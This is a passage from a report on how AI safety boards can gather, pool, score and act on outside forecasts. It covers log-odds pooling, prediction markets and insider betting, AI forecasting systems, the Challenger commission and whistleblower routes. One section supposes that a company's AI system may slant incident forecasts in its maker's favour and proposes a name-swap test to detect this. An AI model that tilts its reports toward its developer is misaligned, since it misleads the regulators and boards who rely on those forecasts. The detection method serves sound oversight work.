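In the second row, one person who says 0.1% lowers the average of log-odds from 71% to 26%. That is reasonable if she has an excellent record and a good argument, but badly misleading if she misread the question. The average of log-odds therefore suits panels whose members have shown they are well calibrated.

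The third row resembles the disagreements about AI catastrophe. The pooling method changes the answer more than thirtyfold, so the board should look at all three forecasts rather than rely on one pooled number. It also shouldn't extremise the forecasts, because it has no resolved questions from which to choose a multiplier.

Extremising from 50% can also push a forecast the wrong way. Suppose 5% of past models had a serious safety incident within a year, and every panellist says 10% for a new model because of something they have noticed about it. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 lowers the forecast to 4%, although all the new evidence pointed up. It is better to extremise from the base rate:

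new log-odds = base + 1.5 × (pooled − base)

Here base is the log-odds of 5% and pooled is the log-odds of 10%. The answer is 14%.

A multiplier of 1, which leaves the forecast unchanged, is the sensible default for a panel with no record. In the first example, 79% gets a better expected Brier score than 71% only if such events happen more than 75% of the time. After a few dozen questions have resolved, the board can find the multiplier that would have given the best scores, then test it on later questions.

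### Scoring the panel

Before the panel starts, the organiser should record two rival forecasts for every question, one from the recent trend and one that assumes no change. To turn a trend line into a probability, the organiser can check how far earlier trend lines missed over the same length of time. A simple measure compares the panel with each rival:

skill = 1 − (panel's Brier score / rival's Brier score)

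Suppose over 20 questions the panel scores 0.16, the trend line 0.17 and the no-change forecast 0.24. The panel's skill is 33% against no change but only 6% against the trend, and 6% on 20 questions could easily be luck. If the panel still can't beat the trend line after many more questions, the board should use the trend line wherever one exists and keep the panel for the other questions.

The questions should also be uncertain enough to show differences in forecasting skill. Dominus found that half the market questions on ForecastBench had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Almost anyone can score well on such questions by following the price.

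The board can then give more weight to the more accurate panellists, but early scores are mostly noise. One way to allow for this is to shrink each person's lead over the panel's average score:

expected lead = observed lead × n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of questions the person has answered, and k is the number at which luck and skill affect the scores equally. If k is 30, we should expect someone who leads by 0.04 after ten questions to lead by only 0.01 in future. If they had the same lead after 90 questions, we should expect a future lead of 0.03. Records on different classes of question should stay separate.

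### Panels and prediction markets

A prediction market does some of this automatically, because its price can change at any hour and people who think they know more can bet more. But the price doesn't include traders' reasons, and a market needs enough traders who care about the question. Bloomberg Law's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies* reports that company and financial questions account for only about 1% of trading on Kalshi, or $800 million. Presumably, most of that money isn't on questions a safety board would ask.

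Markets are also awkward for questions that depend on a decision, because they have to refund everyone's money if the condition isn't met, as the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Earlier studies found that well-pooled polls can match or beat markets, so a board gives up little accuracy by choosing a panel. It also gets to hear the panel's arguments.

Prediction markets have worked surprisingly well inside companies. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) analysed markets run by Google, Ford and a materials company referred to as Firm X. The markets had few traders and weak incentives, and employees might have had their own reasons to favour an answer. The markets still improved on experts' forecasts at all three firms, reducing the mean squared error by as much as 25%. In this report's terms, both the traders and the experts were mostly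 insiders, so the study shows the value of asking many insiders, not of asking outsiders.

The largest flaw was at Google, where employees were too optimistic about outcomes good for the company. More experienced and successful traders bet against this bias, and the markets' errors generally shrank over time. In an earlier paper on Google's markets, Cowgill, Zitzewitz and Justin Wolfers found that the optimism came largely from new hires and was stronger after the share price had risen. People who sat near one another also tended to trade alike. An AI company's internal market could have the same problems, especially if the company is growing quickly, and its forecasts of when a safeguard will be ready may need correcting for optimism.

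### Employees who bet on what they know

Public markets also attract employees, who can profit from their employer's confidential information. In February 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using such information in connection with prediction markets. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* also describes an analysis by the data company Unusual Whales, which flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts betting on OpenAI's products. Before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date. All of them had opened within 40 hours of the announcement.

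Release dates are a natural target for insider trading. In December 2025, traders using a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them, The Information reported. The timing looks suspicious, but some traders will guess right by chance, and nobody has shown that these ones worked at OpenAI.

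In the largest case, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged a Google engineer in May 2026 with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. Prosecutors allege that he risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket and made about $1.2 million using confidential data. According to Fortune (2026), the data were Google's unpublished rankings of the year's most popular searches. The bets had nothing to do with AI capabilities. No court has yet tested the charges.

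Few employers seem to have prepared for this. Semafor contacted more than 100 companies, law firms, banks and other businesses for *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026), and few had explicit rules on prediction markets. OpenAI was an exception.

Inside information can make a price more accurate, and Polymarket's chief executive once praised his site for giving people a financial reason to reveal it. But the benefit to a safety board is small. The flagged bets were mostly about product launches, and a price that moves 40 hours before a launch comes too late for a board that needs months of warning. Betting also gives employees bad incentives, because someone who has bet that a safety test will finish late can profit by delaying it.

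A company that wants an internal market should therefore use play money and small prizes, and ban bets by staff on their own projects. Staff who give confidential forecasts to a board, with permission and for a flat fee, can pass on the same knowledge without taking anyone's money.

### AI forecasting systems

A board may also be able to get a decent outside view from an AI system in minutes. The best systems add forecasting software to one or more language models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes Cassi AI's system, which breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards anything irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another analyses their reasoning to produce a final probability.

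Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says an AI system can do a week of his research in half an hour. Preseen's system once read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia.

These systems are now about as accurate as very good human forecasters on short-term questions. Metaculus's professionals led the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question in the results that Wilson published in December 2026. On a yes-or-no question, the score is

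100 × ln(professionals' probability / AI systems' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that happened. A lead of 0.26 is therefore like saying 70.2% when the other side says 70%. It was nowhere near statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals' lead of 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 was like saying 70% against 57%. Individual professionals still took six of the top ten places in summer 2026, but they had taken nine the season before.

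Results were similar in the Metaculus Cup, a public tournament of about 50 questions. Alexander reports in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that humans took the top two places in spring 2026 and Preseen's system came third. In late August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first. De Neufville compares these tournaments to exhibition matches because they don't test people and AI systems head to head under strict conditions.

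### How strong is the claim of parity?

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that leading AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. It had compared each system's accuracy with the superforecasters', and none of the differences was statistically significant (p = 0.41 for Cassi's system, about 0.15 for two from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind). The institute describes the evidence as more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

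Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer, made three main objections:

- The superforecasters answered only once, in July 2024, mostly working alone and with little chance to update. AI systems have answered different questions since.
- Many questions can be answered from databases, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Decision makers tend to ask about new situations with little data.
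- AI systems may be copying market prices. One model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been shown.

The first objection is strong. The institute adjusts for question difficulty, but it concedes that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also cited Metaculus's professionals as leading "by a large margin". That was true in 2025, but the gap had nearly closed by spring 2026.

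Dominus tested the third objection by comparing 527 ForecastBench entries with the market prices that forecasters could see. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. The two that came closest to doing so were Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had a Brier score of 0.083 on 57 questions, against the market's 0.100. Both had been singled out in the public argument before the analysis, so it is fair to give their results more weight than if they had been picked from the 527 afterwards. Cassi's results are therefore some evidence that its system adds information of its own, although a forecast close to the price doesn't show how a system produced it.

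The analysis should worry boards, because few questions about a particular company's safety have a market price. ForecastBench runs its own basic models with and without the price. Without it, they scored 51.5 on an index where always answering 50% scores 50. With it, they scored 68.1, still less than the 70.9 they would have got by repeating the price. The specialised systems have research tools that these models lack, so they would presumably do better, but a board should still test any system on questions that have no market before relying on it.

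The Financial Times compared an AI system with markets on the US central bank's interest rate decisions. The AI did about as well as the market, but its explanations cited market prices as an important source. Good Judgment says that its superforecasters did better, and points to a September 2025 rate cut that they gave a 100% chance while the market was in the low 90s. This single example is weak evidence. A 92% forecast that comes true already has a Brier score of 0.0064, where 0 is perfect, and anyone who keeps giving 100% forecasts will eventually be badly wrong.

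### Conditional and long-range questions

Boards often want to know what will happen if they choose one option over another, and AI systems may be weaker at these conditional questions. Alexander reports that about a year before his November 2026 article, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought the systems were improving but still behind the best superforecasters, though nobody yet has good measurements of the current systems.

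Forecasts of a decision's effect can't be scored in real life, so the institute is testing AI systems on *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on from that point many times to measure the effect. Failure in the game would be a clear warning that a system may also fail with real companies, though success wouldn't guarantee that it works there.

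Long-range accuracy is mostly unknown. In early 2026 Good Judgment noted that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far were mainly short-term and rich in data. A system or person with an excellent record of forecasting three months ahead may have no skill at forecasting ten years ahead.

AI systems have also shared people's errors in forecasting AI progress. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI published its solution to one in September. An AI forecast therefore isn't an independent check on a human panel's view of AI progress, since both may rely too much on the same past years, when progress was slower.

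For now, an AI system is best used as another rival forecast, alongside the trend line. The organiser can also use it to find base rates for the briefing and to update forecasts daily between meetings. Five systems built on similar models and reading the same news shouldn't get five votes. The board also shouldn't drop its panel to save money. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) argues that much of the value of forecasting comes from making experts and decision makers think through a problem together.

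### Is a company's AI system an outsider?

An AI system asked about its own developer can lack both an insider's knowledge and an outsider's independence. Suppose a regulator asks a Google DeepMind system whether the company will have a serious safety incident next year. The system won't have access to recent unpublished results unless the company has connected it to internal documents. It has no job or shares to protect, but the company chose its training and instructions, and either could make its answer too favourable, even if nobody intended that.

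Forecasting start-ups don't fully solve this problem, because many build on large companies' models. Harford finds it "not wholly reassuring" that accurate forecasts may come from systems controlled by the world's most powerful companies.

A board can look for favouritism by asking systems from two companies about both. In this invented example, each gives the chance of a serious incident within a year:

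| | Incident at company A | Incident at company B |
|---|---|---|
| Company A's system | 10% | 20% |
| Company B's system | 18% | 12% |

Each system puts the chance eight percentage points lower for its own maker than the rival's system does. This could reflect bias in favour of the maker, bias against the rival, or a difference in the systems' information. If the pattern lasts over many questions, the board can compare the forecasts with the outcomes to see which were biased. Until then, it should leave a system's forecasts about its own maker out of the pool. The board can also run a quick test for bias by replacing the companies' names with invented ones, though a detailed question may still reveal which company it concerns.

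A regulator that types a confidential briefing into a company's AI system may reveal to the company what the regulator is investigating. The regulator can avoid this by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers. Such a model may forecast less accurately than the best commercial ones, so the regulator should first test it on questions that aren't sensitive.

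## Getting outside judgement into a safety decision

A board can have an excellent panel and still ignore it. NASA and the US intelligence agencies had useful estimates, but the people making decisions either never saw them or had no reason to use them.

### What the Challenger commission added

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid-fuel boosters because the cold had stiffened its rubber O-ring seals. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch in such cold weather. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. A presidential commission later found that the officials who made the final decision hadn't known about the engineers' opposition.

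In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the high figures, and managers gave the very low ones. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

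Officials treated earlier successful flights as evidence of safety. But even if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of getting through the 24 flights before Challenger without a loss was 79%, so that record was only weak evidence for the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. Shuttles eventually flew 135 missions, and two were lost. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

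Louis Ullian, the range safety officer at the launch site, had already taken the outside view by counting 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, and that great care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets were unmanned, and that the chance of success on a manned flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

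He also collected estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a mission to fail:

| Who estimated | Chance per flight |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The engineers clearly didn't all agree, and those who worked for the manufacturer were far more optimistic than NASA's own. The consultant was the nearest thing to an outsider, and was probably too pessimistic. No main engine ever destroyed a shuttle. The chance of 135 flights without such a loss is 64% at the Marshall engineers' figure but only 13% at 1.5 in 100. (NASA improved the engines over the years, which makes this a rough test.)

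The outsiders on the commission didn't need to know more about rockets than the engineers did. At a televised hearing, Feynman dipped a piece of O-ring material in iced water to show that it lost its springiness when cold. Another member, General Donald Kutyna, had pointed him towards this effect. Kutyna said years later that he had learned of it from Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, who had quietly handed him a NASA test document. The knowledge came from inside NASA, and Feynman could make it public without risking a career there.

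The commission had the power to question staff, but it began work only after the accident. A board can use the same method before an accident by collecting estimates separately from each level of a company, before managers summarise them. At NASA, averaging the two groups' estimates in log-odds would have given about 1 in 3,000 and hidden the most alarming fact, that the estimates differed a thousandfold.

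### Why intelligence agencies ignored their own market

Intelligence analysts did have a formal way to report their probabilities, through the classified prediction market in the "30% better" dispute. The market ran from 2010 to 2020 and collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. Its forecasts appeared in only about two finished intelligence reports a year, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022). None of the people interviewed for the paper knew of any attempt to put forecasts from polls like the Good Judgment Project's into a finished report.

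Nobody was permanently responsible for the market. The National Intelligence Council took it on and then handed it back to IARPA, whose job is to develop new methods, not to run them indefinitely. The funding ended in 2020.

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals. Fifteen described bureaucratic obstacles. For example, analysts gained nothing by citing the market, and some may have feared a permanent record of their mistakes. Fourteen said decision makers lacked interest, and one of them complained that the tools made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". Twelve thought people didn't know how well the forecasts had done. Only two said the tools were hard to use, and only two said people distrusted the method.

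These numbers are rough because they come mainly from answers to a question about how to make future forecasting projects last, and an answer counted towards a reason if any one of the three researchers thought it fitted. Most interviewees already had some connection with forecasting. The agencies may also have had better reasons for their indifference than the paper suggests, since Mandel disputed that the market had beaten ordinary reports. Still, more accurate forecasts alone probably wouldn't have fixed a system that nobody had to use.

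Companies have had similar trouble. Google abandoned its first internal prediction market in 2011 and started another in 2020, according to *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (Schwartz 2024). The first market had beaten the company's experts, so poor accuracy doesn't explain why it closed. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that more than 10,000 employees made over 175,000 predictions on the second market in about a year, but Schwartz says it was hard to turn them into anything decision makers could act on. mwstory, a former member of the Good Judgment Project, writes in *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments* that the few organisations that tried such systems have mostly given them up.

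Political opposition can stop a forecasting system before it produces anything. After the September 2001 attacks, John Poindexter of the Pentagon's research agency proposed a prediction market for the intelligence community, according to Defense One's *This Is How America's Spies Could Find the Next National Security Threat* (2014). The Pentagon cancelled the project in 2003 after senators accused it of inviting people to bet on terrorism.

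In a more encouraging case, a bureau of the US State Department used a Good Judgment Project tournament to help decide how much to invest in technology for clearing drug crops by hand in Colombia. The think tank CNAS (2017) found that forecasts had the most effect when they differed from the office's consensus and the office had a framework for turning numbers into a decision.

### Four things to settle before the forecast arrives

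A board has to decide who must read the forecast, what probability triggers action, whether anyone must answer it, and what becomes public.

At least one reader should have the power to delay the release, and another should have no financial reason to want it on time. This can be hard to arrange. Anthropic's oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can appoint four of the company's seven directors. But the company's seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders can together dissolve the trust, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Each founder holds shares worth more than $20 billion, and employees together hold an estimated $232 billion. The people who could dissolve the trust may therefore lose a great deal of money if a safety decision lowers the share price.

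The board should write down its trigger and exactly what counts as the event, because people tend to loosen such rules. Feynman describes this happening with the shuttle's engines. At first, two sample engines had to run without failure for twice the period NASA wanted to certify. When turbine blades began to crack, NASA set a limit equivalent to 1,375 seconds at full power, the point at which inspectors had found the earliest cracks, which left no margin. Officials then argued that only a broken blade counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. If every change needs a date, a reason and a signature, a later reader can at least see when all the changes have loosened the rule.

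A forecast is harder to ignore when someone has a duty to answer it. Fifteen of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees supported requiring analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Others feared that analysts would treat this as a formality. American law similarly requires the Secretary of Transportation to reply in writing within 90 days to each recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board, with reasons for any refusal. A board could keep the answers from becoming routine by requiring one only when a forecast crosses the trigger or differs widely from the company's own estimate.

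Publishing a forecast immediately could help attackers or move the share price, and panellists may tone down a number they know will make headlines. But if the forecast stays secret forever, nobody outside can tell whether the board listened. A sensible compromise is to give a regulator a sealed copy on the day of the decision, then publish the forecast and the written answer after a fixed period, leaving out anything still dangerous to reveal.

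Acting on a forecast also makes it harder to score. If a panel gives a 30% chance of an incident and the board adds a safeguard, an uneventful year doesn't show that the panel was wrong. The organiser should therefore include some questions whose answers don't depend on what the board does.

### When the pooling rule makes the decision

Suppose a precaution costs 1 and would certainly avert a loss of 20. It pays on average if

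probability × 20 > 1

which means above 5%. Insiders put the chance of the loss at 3% and outsiders put it at 8%.

| | Plain average | Average in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled probability | 5.5% | 4.9% |
| Expected loss averted | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| Cost of the precaution | 1 | 1 |
| Decision | Take it | Skip it |

Both rules are defensible, so an executive who sees the forecasts first can choose the rule that gives the answer she wants. The panel's make-up matters just as much. If everyone gives their group's figure, the median of four insiders and eight outsiders is 8%, while the median of seven insiders and five outsiders is 3%. The board must fix the rule and the panel before anyone forecasts.

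The board can choose the rule by asking why the groups disagree. If one group is right and the board has no idea which, the plain average is correct. The precaution is then worth taking, because it gains 0.6 on average if the outsiders are right and wastes 0.4 if the insiders are. If both groups have read the same evidence and differ only in judgement, the case for averaging log-odds is stronger.

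The size of the loss needs the same treatment. The insiders' 3% justifies the precaution if the loss is more than about 33 times the precaution's cost, and the outsiders' 8% fails to justify it if the loss is less than 12.5 times the cost. Whom the board believes matters only between those values. One of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees thought that high-stakes choices rarely depend on whether a chance is 20% or 40%. That is true of this precaution, which is justified at either figure, but not of one that is justified only above 30%.

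Few safeguards work perfectly. If this one averts the loss only half the time, the trigger doubles to 10% and both groups' figures fall below it. A board should therefore ask the panel both how likely the loss is and how much the precaution would reduce that chance.

### Routes that already exist

Outsiders and worried insiders can already reach decision makers through the five routes below, in addition to the embedded assessments and audits described earlier. None of the five involves scoring anyone's judgement.

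| Route | How well informed | Who hears it | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | Can ask for company documents | A regulator with powers to act | Alerts come only after the news has broken |
| UN scientific panel | Mostly public evidence | Every government, none of which has to act | Findings that no event could contradict |
| California's whistleblower protection | Very well | Managers, directors or the state | No reports, while staff voice fears in private |
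| Public resignation | Well, up to the day of leaving | The press and the public | The company answers a different point |
| Open statement | Usually public evidence | The press and the public | More signatures but no change in any decision |

Under the EU AI Act, a panel of independent experts can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission may then investigate but doesn't have to. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a company if it already has some reason for suspicion. To see whether this system works, a reader could compare the date of each alert with the date the danger became public, and count the alerts that led to no action.

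The General Assembly created the United Nations panel in 2025. Its 40 members write an annual report for governments, which must be relevant to policy without recommending any. The report can give governments a shared account of the evidence, but it can't determine whether a board should release a particular model. The need for broad agreement may also push members towards vague wording such as "risks may increase", which is compatible with any outcome. Dates and probabilities would make the report much more useful, even if members gave them as ranges.

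California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to providing the protected way to raise concerns that Thiokol's engineers lacked. Frontier AI developers may not punish certain employees for telling a manager or the authorities about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and share its reports with directors at least every quarter. But the protection covers only employees who assess or manage the most serious safety risks. It would probably exclude a contractor's staff, such as Thiokol's engineers. It is also unclear whether it helps an employee whose only evidence is that she estimates the risk at 3% and her manager at 0.01%.

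Some companies had their own channels for staff to raise concerns. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* list an emergency alert system and a forum for general concerns. If nobody reports anything, it could be because nothing is wrong or because staff are afraid to speak up. It would help a board tell the difference if an anonymous survey asked staff whether they had kept a serious safety concern to themselves.

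Resigning in public gets far more attention. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left in September 2026 and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". The company replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that other AI researchers backed the warning and the Pentagon rejected it.

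Someone who resigns in protest gives up a lot, so the resignation is good evidence of sincerity, but it is weaker evidence of danger. If one employee in a thousand would quit in protest even at a well-run company, a company the size of Anthropic, with about 5,300 staff, would have about five such resignations. A board should look for a particular claim that it can check, such as that the company skipped a test. It should also ask soon, because someone who has left no longer sees new results. A company's safeguards can be the strongest in its industry and still be too weak.

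Open statements collect many names but usually add little information. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories included the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go faster. Although the coalition was strikingly broad, everyone signed the same text, so their separate errors can't cancel out as they would in a pooled forecast. Most of them are also outsiders, and Hart's Nobel prize in economics doesn't show that he can judge AI safeguards well.

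The organisers' charges are more useful than the list of names. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists three: that Anthropic promotes self-improving AI to investors while warning about it, that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. Anyone can check these against the company's prospectus, the old and new versions of its safety policy, and its lobbying records, but whether they add up to recklessness is a matter of judgement.

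Anthropic's reply was more general. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said that the company wants to get AI companies to compete on safety, and that it remains true to its vision. At the listing, Amodei promised to pace AI development, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". That commitment is stronger, but the company decides how much confidence is enough, so an outsider could rarely show that it had broken the promise.

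A regulator could learn more from the dispute by asking both sides to forecast the same events. It might ask whether Anthropic will announce by the end of 2027 that it has delayed a finished model by at least 60 days for safety reasons. It might also ask whether an outside assessor will report by then that the company released a model before completing a test its own policy required. If the critics and the company give similar probabilities, they disagree mainly about what counts as safe. If the probabilities are far apart, the regulator can later score both sides' forecasts.
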